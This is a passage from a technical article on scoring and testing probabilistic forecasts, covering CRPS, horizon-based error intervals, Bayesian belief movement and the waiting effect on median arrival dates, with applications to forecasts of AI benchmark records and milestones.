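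Suppose a forecaster gives a benchmark record a 25 percent chance of ending at 80, a 50 percent chance of 85 and a 25 percent chance of 90. Then F is 0.25 between 80 and 85, and 0.75 between 85 and 90. If the record ends at 90, the CRPS is 5 × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75² = 3.125. If it ends at 85, the CRPS is 5 × 0.25² + 5 × (0.75 − 1)² = 0.625. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected score is 1.875. Leaving out the uncertainty and reporting only "85" would give a worse expected score of 2.5.

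The CRPS also gives credit for being close. If the outcome is 86, which this forecaster thought impossible, the forecast gets a CRPS of 1.125 but a log score of minus infinity. As Krüger and Plett point out, the CRPS doesn't require a probability density, so it can handle forecasts made of separate lumps of probability, like this one.

### Too few errors at each horizon

A weather service that forecasts tomorrow's temperature every day collects 365 errors a year at the same horizon. Fixed-event forecasts provide much less evidence about any one horizon. Krüger and Plett's 1,307 forecasts of German growth had 525 horizons, or about 2.5 errors per horizon, which is too few to estimate an 80 percent range. One also can't simply combine the errors from all horizons, since forecasts should become more accurate as the date nears.

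Krüger and Plett borrowed errors from neighboring horizons. They took each point forecast as given and modeled only its error, so they didn't need to know how the forecasters had produced it. If 80 percent of errors at some horizon lie between −2 and +2 percentage points, a forecast of 1 percent growth gets a range from −1 to 3 percent.

They measured the horizon in weeks, up to two years, and assumed that the typical error grows with the horizon and eventually levels off. In a simple model of weekly growth, errors changed little at horizons under 10 weeks, rose steeply between about 20 and 70 weeks, and changed little beyond 80. This S-shape arises because annual growth compares one year's average output with the previous year's. Growth in early January affects the year's average far more than growth in late December because it raises output for almost the whole year.

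Their "Gaussian" model assumes normally distributed errors whose standard deviation at horizon h is

σₕ = θ₁ / (1 + exp(−(h − θ₂)/θ₃)).

Here θ₁ is the level at which the standard deviation flattens out, θ₂ is the horizon at which it is half that level, and θ₃ sets how gradually it changes. For a benchmark with θ₁ = 8 points, θ₂ = 26 weeks and θ₃ = 8 weeks, the standard deviation would be 7.7 points at 52 weeks ahead, 4 points at 26 weeks and 0.5 points at 4 weeks. Krüger and Plett chose the parameter values that gave the best CRPS.

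They also tried two models that don't assume a normal curve. The "decomposition" model treats overestimates and underestimates as equally likely, and assumes that large errors become more common at longer horizons. The "flexible" model makes a weaker assumption about how errors grow and allows errors to be lopsided.

Krüger and Plett tested the models by leaving out one target year at a time, fitting each model to the other years, and scoring its 80 percent intervals for the missing year. This makes good use of a short record, but it is easier than real forecasting because a model tested on 2005 can learn from the errors of 2015. The German forecasts came from ten institutions, including the Bundesbank and the International Monetary Fund. For the United States, Krüger and Plett used the Philadelphia panel's average forecasts from 1981 onward and compared the models' intervals with the panel's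 own probability distributions.

| Target | Method | Coverage (%) | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German growth | Gaussian | 79 | 2.71 | 5.81 |
| German growth | Flexible | 78 | 2.97 | 6.35 |
| US growth | Gaussian | 77 | 2.30 | 4.11 |
| US growth | Panel's distributions | 86 | 2.97 | 4.48 |
| US inflation | Gaussian | 78 | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| US inflation | Panel's distributions | 86 | 2.25 | 3.35 |

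A curve with a few parameters, fitted to past errors, described the uncertainty better than the forecasters did. The panel's ranges contained more than 80 percent of the outcomes, but only because they were very wide, especially close to the target date. Part of the excess width may come from averaging many people's distributions. When Krüger and Plett averaged the panelists' percentiles instead, the ranges became narrower and contained fewer of the outcomes, but the scores hardly changed.

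In the German results, the Gaussian intervals had an average width of 2.71 and an average score of 5.81, so penalties for misses account for the remaining 3.10. About 21 percent of outcomes fell outside their intervals, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Some of the worst misses came in 2020, when forecasts made before the pandemic were far too high and some made in the middle of the year were too low. The models assume that the size of errors depends only on the horizon, so they can't widen intervals in more turbulent times.

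Pooling forecasts made at different horizons doesn't add outcomes to score them against. The 1,307 German forecasts cover only 32 years, and forecasts of the same year share shocks. In Krüger and Plett's simulations, spreading 500 forecasts over 60 years instead of 30 improved the intervals at least as much as doubling the number of forecasts over 30 years. A benchmark that has existed for three years has only three year-end records, however many people forecast them.

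### Converting to a fixed horizon

A forecast distribution for this year should be narrower in October than in January, so a central bank can't compare the two to learn whether uncertainty about the next twelve months has risen. Some economists therefore convert fixed-event forecasts into fixed-horizon ones. In early October, with a quarter of the year left, a simple rule is to give this year's forecast a weight of one quarter and next year's three quarters. If the two growth forecasts are 2 and 4 percent, the blend is 3.5 percent.

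Other researchers choose the weights more carefully. Knüppel and Vladu (2016) chose weights that minimize the expected squared error of point forecasts, according to the slides for *From fixed event to fixed horizon density forecasts*. The published version of the work in those slides, *From Fixed‐Event to Fixed‐Horizon Density Forecasts* (Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2024), blends whole distributions from the Philadelphia panel. Its weights make the PIT values of the blended forecasts as evenly distributed as possible.

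Unlike Krüger and Plett's intervals, the blend does not refer to the original target date, and it cannot be used for efficiency tests. Blending also suits growth rates better than benchmark records. If one new model will lift a record from 60 to 90 sometime next year, the halfway blend of the two year-end forecasts is 75, a value the record may never take.

### Do forecasters narrow their distributions as they learn?

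In the simplest model of learning, news can only make a forecaster more certain. *Precision* is one divided by the variance. If the forecaster's beliefs and the news both follow normal distributions with known variances, and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

new precision = old precision + precision of the news.

If a forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points, its variance is 16. Equally precise news doubles the precision, which halves the variance to 8 and lowers the standard deviation to about 2.8. News can't lower the precision, and worthless news, which has a precision of zero, leaves the forecast unchanged.

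Manzan (2021), in *Are professional forecasters Bayesian?*, checked this prediction against individual forecasters' distributions for growth and inflation in the United States and the euro area. The forecasters, who could update every quarter, often reported a wider distribution than the quarter before, especially after a large surprise in the latest data, whether good or bad.

Widening was also more likely when the previous distribution had been very narrow, partly because the survey asks forecasters to assign probabilities to fixed ranges, such as 2 to 3 percent and 3 to 4 percent. A forecaster who is sure that growth will be close to 2.5 percent puts all the probability in the first range. If good news moves that estimate to 3 percent, they must split the probability between the two ranges, so the measured variance rises even though they are no less sure.

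Manzan also applied Patton and Timmermann's regression on forecast revisions, replacing point forecasts with precisions and the outcome with the final precision. The test requires a zero intercept and slopes of one, and most of the forecasters failed it.

Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) argue in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* that the regression doesn't work for variances or precisions. Revisions to an efficient point forecast average zero, but Bayesian learning predicts that a variance should fall over time, so its revisions should average less than zero. An intercept of zero and slopes of one would rule out that decline.

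Dropping the requirement about the intercept doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one quarter's news always halves the variance. A forecaster who starts with a variance of 16 one year and 8 in another will move to 8 and 4. The starting variances differ by 8 and the updated ones by 4, so the slope is 0.5, even though the forecaster has followed Bayes' rule. Clements and colleagues prove that the slope is also below one in a standard model in which large shocks make further large shocks more likely.

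They tested instead whether each forecaster's average variance fails to decline from quarter to quarter, using a *monotonicity test* that Patton and Timmermann designed for point forecasts. A companion test compares the fourth-quarter variance with each earlier one and checks that the average squared change is at least as large when the starting quarter is earlier. Neither test requires knowing the outcome, and the inequalities they check remain valid even if the economy's behavior changes over time.

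The two kinds of test led to opposite conclusions. Among 37 US forecasters with at least seven complete years of growth forecasts, 31 failed the regression test at the 10 percent level, while none failed either monotonicity test. For inflation, 29 of 36 failed the regression test, while two failed one monotonicity test and three failed the other. Across all the surveys, variables and measures of uncertainty, at least 70 percent of forecasters failed the regression test with both requirements, and never more than 17 percent failed a given monotonicity test.

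Clements and colleagues are persuasive about the regression, but their tests are compatible with many of the episodes that Manzan describes. The tests concern averages, so a forecaster can pass despite widening the distribution in some quarters. With as few as seven years of data per person, the tests may also miss real failures. Passing also doesn't mean that the distributions have the right width. The Philadelphia panel's distributions narrow during the year, but in Krüger and Plett's data they were still too wide near the end of it.

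Fosten and colleagues developed a similar test for percentiles. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. An efficient forecaster's expected penalty should not rise as the date nears. This test would suit a forecaster who publishes only a range, but its p-values assume that the process behaves the same way throughout, which is doubtful for AI progress.

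### When a distribution should widen

Under Bayes' rule, news cannot raise the variance of a forecast on average, but a particular piece of news can. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 percent chance of an ordinary year, in which a benchmark record will end near 60 with a standard deviation of 2. There is also a 10 percent chance that a new kind of model will appear, in which case the record will end near 75 with a standard deviation of 10. The overall standard deviation is 5.8. It should rise to 10 if a laboratory announces the new kind of model, and fall to 2 if the forecaster learns that no such model is coming. The variance therefore falls from 33.85 to an average of 13.6, even though it rises to 100 in one case out of ten.

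Manzan's finding about large surprises fits this pattern. He describes theories in which an unlikely event leads people to doubt the model behind their forecast and adopt a different one. A forecaster who does this departs from the simple normal model but may be reasoning well.

Real surveys contain episodes like this. In *Here is the News*, Boero, Smith and Wallis studied forecasts of UK inflation and growth that the Bank of England collected between 1996 and 2005. The average distribution generally narrowed as the target date approached, and faster near the end. But uncertainty about both variables rose in early 1999, after a financial crisis and several interest-rate changes, and uncertainty about inflation rose again in 2001, when inflation was unusually volatile. The Bank's own committee nearly doubled the standard deviation of its shortest-range inflation forecast that November. Some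 other increases came when the questionnaire's layout might have confused respondents, so it is worth checking the form before attributing a wider distribution to news.

### Benchmark scores near the ceiling

The same scoring rules work for benchmark forecasts, but intervals based on past errors need adjusting when the highest possible benchmark result is 100. A symmetric interval of 96 ± 6 runs from 90 to 102. Cutting it off at 100 improves the interval score by 2 points whatever the outcome. The record also cannot fall, so if it is already 94, the interval should not start below 94.

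Errors from earlier in a benchmark's life are a poor guide here, even at the same horizon, because a record of 50 has far more room to move than one of 95. One remedy is to model errors on the log-odds scale, ln(s/(100 − s)), where s is the score. A range of one unit either side of 50 on this scale runs from 27 to 73 in ordinary points, while the same range around 90 runs from 77 to 96, which is narrower and lopsided. The forecaster should convert the interval back to points before scoring it, because a score of 100 is infinite on the log-odds scale.

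A record that may not change also complicates the interpretation of coverage and PIT values, though the CRPS needs no correction. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the record will stay at 94. The 10th percentile is then 94, and the outcome can never fall below it. A calibrated 80 percent interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, will therefore contain the outcome 90 percent of the time, so high coverage doesn't show that the forecaster was too cautious. The PIT values will be uneven because every year in which the record doesn't change has a value of exactly 0.3.

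But a low CRPS becomes less impressive as the record approaches the ceiling. Once the record is 96 out of 100, a forecaster who ignores all further news and answers "96" can be wrong by at most 4 points.

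## How much should the probability of reaching a milestone by a deadline move?

A forecaster who gives a milestone a 30 percent chance of arriving by a deadline will eventually revise that to 0 or 100 percent. The forecaster can learn only a limited amount along the way, which limits how much the probability should move on average. This makes it possible to test, without knowing what news forecasters saw, whether they change their minds too much or too little.

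### Movement and uncertainty

The outcome of a deadline question is 1 or 0, so the probability p is also the expected value of the outcome. Like any efficient forecast of an expected value, p should be a martingale, meaning that the expected value of any future forecast equals the current forecast. The variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), is a convenient measure of uncertainty. It is 0.25 when p is 50 percent, 0.09 at 10 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent.

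The *movement* of a probability is the sum of its squared revisions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule from a correct starting probability, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so over the whole path

E[(p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …] = p₀(1 − p₀).

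The proof takes one revision at a time. If the probability goes from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The probability is a martingale, so given the forecaster's current probability p, the expected value of the revised probability p′ is also p. The expected value of p − p′ is therefore zero for each revision, and so is the expected sum of these differences.

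This holds however the news arrives. For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25 percent, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, and the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 either way. The two first tosses are equally likely, so the expected movement is the average, 0.1875.

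The following path starts at 30 percent and ends with the milestone arriving.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.0225 | −0.0375 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 to 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.60 | 0.1225 | −0.0525 | 0.175 |
| 0.60 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.345 | 0.21 | 0.135 |

The total movement is 0.345, compared with an expected 0.21. The differences are positive when the probability moves toward 50 percent and negative when it moves away. A forecaster with too much movement therefore keeps drifting back toward 50 percent after becoming more confident.

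A point forecast of a benchmark score has no such limit. A forecast that bounces between 40 and 60 may be reasonable if the score could end anywhere from 0 to 100, but not if the forecaster was always sure it would end between 49 and 51. Judging the movement requires knowing the variance the forecaster had in mind, which a probability already contains but a point forecast does not.

### One path and many

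The path in the table isn't evidence of bad judgement. Suppose a perfect forecaster starts at 30 percent and learns nothing more until the question resolves. The movement is 0.7² = 0.49 if the milestone happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Their probability-weighted average is 0.21, but neither path has that movement.

A forecast that moves far more than expected can still be suspicious. Because movement is never negative, it reaches 20 times its expected value in at most 5 percent of cases. For a forecast starting at 30 percent, that cutoff is 4.2. Augenblick and Rabin also derive an upper bound on the variance of movement, which lowers the 5 percent cutoff to about 2.5. A forecaster would need about 40 swings of 25 percentage points each to reach even the lower cutoff.

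You can't tell from a single path that someone moved too little, because a good forecaster's probability may shrink to zero in tiny steps. You can detect too little movement across many paths. If 200 independent questions each start at 50 percent, their total movement should average 50, and it will be between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95 percent of the time.

These limits are loose because they allow for the worst possible pattern of news. Augenblick and Rabin therefore prefer to subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement for each revision, then divide the average difference by its standard error. They also report total movement divided by the total fall in uncertainty, where a ratio of 1.2 means 20 percent too much movement. The calculation works for unresolved questions too, since the fall in uncertainty depends only on the forecasts at the start and end of the period.

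They recommend using this test only when the total movement is at least 3, which takes about 14 resolved questions that start at 30 percent. This threshold guards against false alarms but may not be enough to catch a biased forecaster. In one simulation, the forecaster overstated the strength of each piece of news by 20 percent in log-odds. The test detected this bias in 10 percent of samples with 10 paths, 23 percent with 30 and 62 percent with 100. A test for correlation between consecutive revisions detected it in only 14 percent of samples, even with 100 paths.

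AI milestones would probably need more paths than these simulations suggest, because one new model can change the probabilities of a dozen milestones on the same day.

### How often a low probability should become a high one

There is also a limit on how often a probability should move from one value to another. A probability that starts at p should reach a higher value c at any later point in at most a fraction p/c of cases.

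To see why, let s be the share of cases in which the probability reaches c. When it does, the forecaster believes the milestone has a chance c of happening. If such beliefs are right on average, a share of at least s × c of all cases end in "yes". But only a share p of all cases should end that way, so s × c ≤ p, and s ≤ p/c.

A forecast that starts at 30 percent should therefore reach 60 percent at most half of the time, and 90 percent at most a third of the time. One that starts at 5 percent should reach 50 percent at most a tenth of the time. The same argument applies to falls, using the probability of "no". A forecast that starts at 30 percent should drop to 10 percent at most 78 percent of the time (0.7/0.9).

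If someone gave a 5 percent chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by some date and it then happened, they may just have been unlucky. If the same happened with five of their twenty 5 percent forecasts, it would be hard to attribute to bad luck unless the milestones were closely related. The starting points must be fixed in advance, because measuring the rise from the lowest point in a long series of forecasts will show large swings even when the forecasts are good.

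### Falling probabilities as the deadline nears

If nothing happens, the probability of reaching a milestone by a deadline should usually fall, because less time is left for it to happen. The simplest case is a constant hazard, in which the chance of arrival per unit of time stays the same. With hazard h and s years left, the probability is

p = 1 − e^(−hs).

A 50 percent chance of reaching a milestone within a year implies a constant hazard of 0.69 per year. The chance that the milestone doesn't arrive during the year is 0.5, so the chance that it doesn't arrive in the first six months is √0.5, or about 0.71. If it hasn't arrived by then, the probability that it will arrive in the remaining six months is about 29 percent.

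| Months left | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the event has not happened (%) | 50 | 41 | 29 | 16 | 6 | 0 |

It may seem that a forecaster who expects this decline should lower the forecast at once. But the forecaster expects it only if the milestone doesn't arrive. There is a 29 percent chance that it will arrive in the first six months, which would raise the probability to 1, and a 71 percent chance that the probability will fall to 0.29. The average is 0.29 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.29, which is 0.50 before rounding. Small, likely declines balance a large, less likely jump, so the probability is still a martingale. (The same waiting pushes the median arrival date later.)

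Good forecasts look bad if the analyst leaves out the jumps in probability that occur when milestones arrive. If the data cover only milestones that haven't arrived yet, or end just before each one arrives, nearly every revision will be downward, and past revisions will seem to predict later ones. The analyst should include the questions that resolved "yes", along with their final move to 1.

Movement in this example also depends heavily on the outcome. The expected movement is 0.25, but with monthly updates it is only 0.02 if the milestone does not arrive by the deadline and averages about 0.48 if it does. A forecaster who does everything right will therefore appear to update too little on half of such questions and too much on the other half.

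The hazard need not be constant. If it is twice as high in the second half of the year as in the first, a probability that starts at 50 percent will be 37 percent after six months without the event, compared with 29 percent under a constant hazard. If a milestone depends on a contest held in December, a forecaster may have no reason to lower the probability before then. News about progress can also outweigh the effect of time passing, so a probability that rises as the deadline nears isn't necessarily a mistake.

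### What too much or too little movement suggests

Augenblick and Rabin compare a Bayesian with four kinds of biased forecaster. In their example, each forecaster starts at 20 percent and receives news that is four times as likely under one outcome as under the other.

| Forecaster | After good news (%) | After bad news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 50 | 6 |
| Overreacts to news | 80 | 2 |
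| Underreacts to news | 33 | 11 |
| Gives the old probability too little weight | 67 | 11 |
| Gives the old probability too much weight | 20 | 2 |

Forecasters tend to move their probabilities too much when they overreact to news or neglect the old probability, and usually move them too little when they underreact or cling to the old probability. The ratio alone isn't enough to tell which of the two causes is responsible in either case. Small errors in weighting the old probability can have a large effect on the ratio. In a simulation with 20 pieces of news, a forecaster who gave the old probability 95 percent of the proper weight had a ratio of 1.14, and one who gave it 75 percent had a ratio of 2.44.

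A bad starting probability can also produce too much movement, even if the forecaster handles all later news correctly. Someone who gives 10 percent to milestones that happen half of the time, and then learns the answers, will have an average movement of 0.41 instead of the 0.09 expected if 10 percent were correct. Brown and Chan (2025) raise this possibility in *How Much Can I Make?*, a study of Americans' beliefs about future wage offers, which found that average movement was more than five times the average fall in uncertainty. For AI milestones, a high ratio might therefore mean that forecasters started out too pessimistic or too optimistic about the technology, not that they overreacted to each announcement.

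Random noise in the reported probabilities always increases expected movement. If each report has an independent error with variance σ², each revision includes the errors of two reports, which add about 2σ² to expected movement. If σ is 3 percentage points, noise adds 0.0018 per revision. Over 100 revisions it adds 0.18, nearly doubling the 0.21 expected for a forecast that starts at 30 percent.

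The effect of rounding is less predictable. In Augenblick and Rabin's main simulation, rounding to the nearest 5 percent barely changed the ratio, while rounding to the nearest 10 percent raised it to 1.09. With other strengths of news, rounding to the nearest 5 percent sometimes lowered the ratio slightly. When a probability declines slowly, coarse rounding increases movement because it combines many small steps into a few large ones. If the forecaster in the constant-hazard example rounds to the nearest 10 percent, the path without the event consists of five 10-point drops, and the movement is 0.05 instead of 0.02.

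One remedy is to record the probability less often, such as once a month. This doesn't change the expected total movement of a good forecast, but noise adds to fewer revisions. Analysts should fix the schedule beforehand, because picking dates after seeing how the probability moved would let them make the total larger or smaller.

### How people update in practice

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to probabilities from three sources. The first was a group of 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The second was FanGraphs, a baseball website whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. The third was Betfair, a British betting exchange whose odds during sports matches they treated as probabilities.

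| Source | Events | Probabilities | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20 percent too much. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would have required random errors with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief was near 50 percent. The tendency was also fairly stable. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. On Betfair, by contrast, much of the excess seems to have come from very small trades, since removing them lowered the ratio to 1.01.

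An average ratio can hide overreactions and underreactions that cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that people usually know whether news is good or bad but are unsure how much it matters, so they treat most news as moderately important, overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence.

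In one experiment by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), 500 people saw a card drawn from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The correct answer depended on how different the decks were. In an earlier draft, the researchers estimated that people switched from overreacting to underreacting when the correct answer was about 64 percent. By their fitted formula, the average person would say about 53 percent when the correct answer was 52 percent, and about 83 percent when it was 90 percent. People treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was.

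Another 500 people, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning at various points in a hypothetical game. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in betting odds and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index. Probabilities derived from these prices moved too much when the outcome was far away. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved either too little or about the right amount.

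Market prices are harder to interpret than stated beliefs, because investors may pay extra for an asset that pays out in bad times. Augenblick and Lazarus (2022), in *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations*, found that investors would have to be implausibly risk-averse for this to explain the movement in option prices. But the experiments are better evidence about individual forecasters, since they don't depend on prices.

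If forecasters of AI milestones behave in the same way, their probabilities will move too much while the deadline is years away and most news is only weakly relevant, and too little near the end, when a single result may almost settle the question. The early and late parts of the paths are therefore worth testing separately.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, tested whether forecasters' updating habits predict their accuracy. They used data on 515 forecasters and 481 questions from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. (The volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's study came from the same project, so the two studies are not independent.) On average, the forecasters made two forecasts per question and changed their probabilities by 20 percentage points at a time. Atanasov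 and colleagues measured updating habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Updating habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent updates | 0.29 |
| Large, frequent updates | 0.37 |
| Small, infrequent updates | 0.39 |
| Large, infrequent updates | 0.43 |

Making small updates and updating frequently seem to help for different reasons. People who made small updates were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. People who updated frequently were not more accurate at first, but they improved more over time.

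Deliberately taking smaller steps may not make forecasts more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update up to 30 percent smaller, the final Brier scores became as much as 4 percent worse. Making the updates 20 to 30 percent larger improved the scores by 0.3 percent. This suggests that the forecasters underreacted slightly, but the same forecasters moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, except for those who took small steps.

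A poor first forecast could explain both results. Someone who starts at 10 percent when the evidence supports 50 may later move to 40. That is a large movement for a forecast that began with so little uncertainty, but it is still not far enough. If poor first forecasts are the cause, making them more carefully is the better remedy. An hour of training, which included advice on using base rates and combining sources, made people's updates 12 percent smaller and their forecasts more accurate, although it never told them to make small updates.

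Half of the tournament's questions lasted less than three months, and many concerned situations that changed gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials that publish a few decisive results. A benchmark record that changes only when a laboratory releases a new model is more like such a trial, so a large, sudden update to an AI forecast is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it was in the tournament.

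## Why does the forecast year move later when nothing has happened?

Suppose someone thinks a milestone is as likely to arrive before the end of 2030 as after it. A year passes, the milestone doesn't arrive and they learn nothing else about AI. They should now give a later median date, because some of the early dates they considered possible have turned out to be wrong. This shift, called the waiting effect, makes revisions to median dates predictable even for a perfect forecaster, and it can be large enough to hide the effect of real news.

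### How far the median should move

Let F(t) be the probability, as judged at the start, that the milestone arrives by date t. If it hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster should discard that probability and scale up the rest so that it adds up to 1. The new probability of arrival by some later date m is

(F(m) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The new median is the date at which this equals one half, which gives

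F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2030 and 60 percent by the end of 2032. If 2027 ends without the milestone, the new median is the date by which the original forecast put the chance of arrival at (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60 percent. The median therefore moves from the end of 2030 to the end of 2032 without any bad news.

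Statisticians have long used this formula to estimate how much longer a machine will run or a patient will live. *reslife* (Wang, Crawford and colleagues, 2023), a software package for such estimates, gives it for the median. *Stochastic comparisons, differential entropy and varentropy for distributions induced by probability density* (Di Crescenzo, Paolillo and Suárez-Llorens, 2021) proves it for every percentile. The new date for percentile p is the date when the original F was p + (1 − p)F(t), so the whole range moves later along with the median.

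The simplest case is a constant hazard λ. Then F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), and the formula gives

m = t + ln 2/λ.

If the hazard λ is constant, the median forecast date is always ln 2/λ years from today. At a hazard of 0.14 per year, that is about five years, so each year that passes without the milestone moves the date one year later.

Other distributions give different speeds. The three forecasters below all start with a median five years away.

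| Forecast | Median at the start | After 1 year without the event | After 5 years without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time in the next ten years | Year 5 | Year 5.5 | Year 7.5 |
| Constant hazard | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
| Hazard of 1/(5 + t), which falls over time | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 15 |

In general, the median moves later at a speed of h(t)/h(m), where h(t) is the hazard today and h(m) is the hazard at the median date. This follows from writing the formula as S(m) = S(t)/2, where S = 1 − F is the probability that the milestone has not arrived. Differentiating gives a speed of f(t)/(2f(m)), where f is the probability density. Since f = hS and 2S(m) = S(t), this simplifies to h(t)/h(m). If the hazard is higher at the median date than today, the median moves later by less than one year for each year that passes.

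Wang and colleagues give an example with a rising hazard, from a curve fitted to medical data. A patient who has gone one year without the event has a median remaining time of 4.2 years. After ten years without it, the median remaining time is 2.9 years. The remaining time has shrunk, but the median date has moved from year 5.2 to year 12.9.

A falling hazard often reflects doubt about how hard a problem is. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to be easy, with a 50 percent chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 5 percent chance. The overall chance for the first year is 27.5 percent. If three years pass without the milestone, the probability that it is easy drops to 13 percent, and the chance of arrival in the next year to 11 percent. The original distribution already implied this update after three years without the milestone, so it too is part of the waiting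 effect.

The passage of time without the event doesn't justify every delay in a forecast. If a forecaster's distribution is a bell curve centered five years away, with a standard deviation of one year, the median should hardly move in the first year. Even after four years without the event, it should be only about ten weeks later than the original date. If this forecaster adds a year to the date every year, something other than waiting is responsible.

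A constant hazard also becomes a less plausible explanation the longer the forecast year keeps moving. A median that stays five years ahead for 20 years is consistent with a constant hazard, but it means the forecaster gave the event only a 1 in 16 chance at the start of taking that long. If the same happens with several unrelated milestones, the forecaster probably set the hazard too high from the start.

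### Why the mean behaves differently

The mean arrival date also moves later when nothing happens, but the possibility of arrival exactly offsets this. Let a be the average remaining wait and h the chance of arrival per unit of time. Over a short period d, the chance of arrival is h × d. If the milestone arrives, the mean date moves earlier by a, from a years ahead to today. If it doesn't, the mean date moves later by about h × d × a. The expected move in each direction is h × d × a, so the average revision is zero and the mean arrival date is a martingale, like any other expected value.

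If a milestone has a constant hazard of 0.2 per year, its mean arrival date is 5 years ahead and its median about 3.5. It has an 18 percent chance of arriving in the first year. If it does, it arrives after 0.48 years on average, and the actual date replaces both forecasts.

| | At the start | If nothing arrives in the first year | If the milestone arrives | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
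| Probability | – | 82% | 18% | – |
| Mean date | Year 5.00 | Year 6.00 | Year 0.48 | 0 |
| Median date | Year 3.47 | Year 4.47 | Year 0.48 | +0.28 years |

So the median's average revision is positive even after counting the cases where the milestone arrives. The median always ends at the actual arrival date, which on average equals the initial mean. Its total expected drift is therefore the initial gap between the mean and the median, or 1.53 years here. The forecaster who thinks all dates in the next ten years are equally likely has no such drift, because that distribution's mean and median are the same. But forecasts of AI milestones usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the mean after the median.

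Mean dates are a problematic alternative because the mean is infinite if the milestone may never arrive, and even a small probability of a very late date can dominate it. *Estimation of mean residual life* (2017) recommends considering the median remaining time for a similar reason, since estimating the mean requires knowing the entire right tail.

A small change in the tail of a forecast can move its mean by more than a year. In July 2025, Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027 and a 1.5 percent chance of a date after 2200. By August, the median was 19 April 2027, two weeks earlier, but the chance of a date after 2200 had risen to 2.3 percent. If that extra 0.8 percent had previously been on dates around 2030, moving it past 2200 would make the mean at least 1.4 years later, even though the median moved earlier.

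### False inefficiency and missing arrivals

Nordhaus's tests can make an efficient forecaster look inefficient when they are applied to median arrival dates. Most obviously, the average revision is above zero. The slope from regressing each revision on the previous one can also be misleading.

Suppose an analyst pools yearly revisions for many milestones that have not arrived. Waiting moves half of the medians later by 0.5 years per year and the other half by 1.5. This effect stays the same for each milestone from year to year and has a variance of 0.25 across milestones. Each revision also includes fresh, unpredictable news with a variance of 0.25. The slope of each revision on the previous one is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. A forecaster who moves only halfway to the correct forecast each time would produce the same slope, even though the forecaster here uses all the news at once.

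Leaving out milestones that have already arrived can make even perfectly calibrated forecasts look much too optimistic. Suppose such forecasts give each of 100 unrelated milestones a constant hazard and a median four years away. After four years, about 50 have arrived, and the medians for the other 50 have all moved from year 4 to year 8. Someone who looks only at the open questions will see only forecasts that moved later. Counting only the resolved questions makes the same forecasts look too pessimistic, because those milestones arrived after 1.8 years on average.

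It is easy to accidentally sample only the milestones that haven't arrived, because people keep discussing them, while forecasts for those that have arrived stop changing. As with deadline questions, a fair sample includes both.

One way to deal with the waiting effect is to calculate where waiting alone would have put the median, and treat only the difference between that date and the new median as news. This requires the full earlier distribution, because the median alone doesn't determine how fast waiting moves it. As an efficiency test, the method is only approximate, because even news can move the median predictably when the distribution is lopsided.

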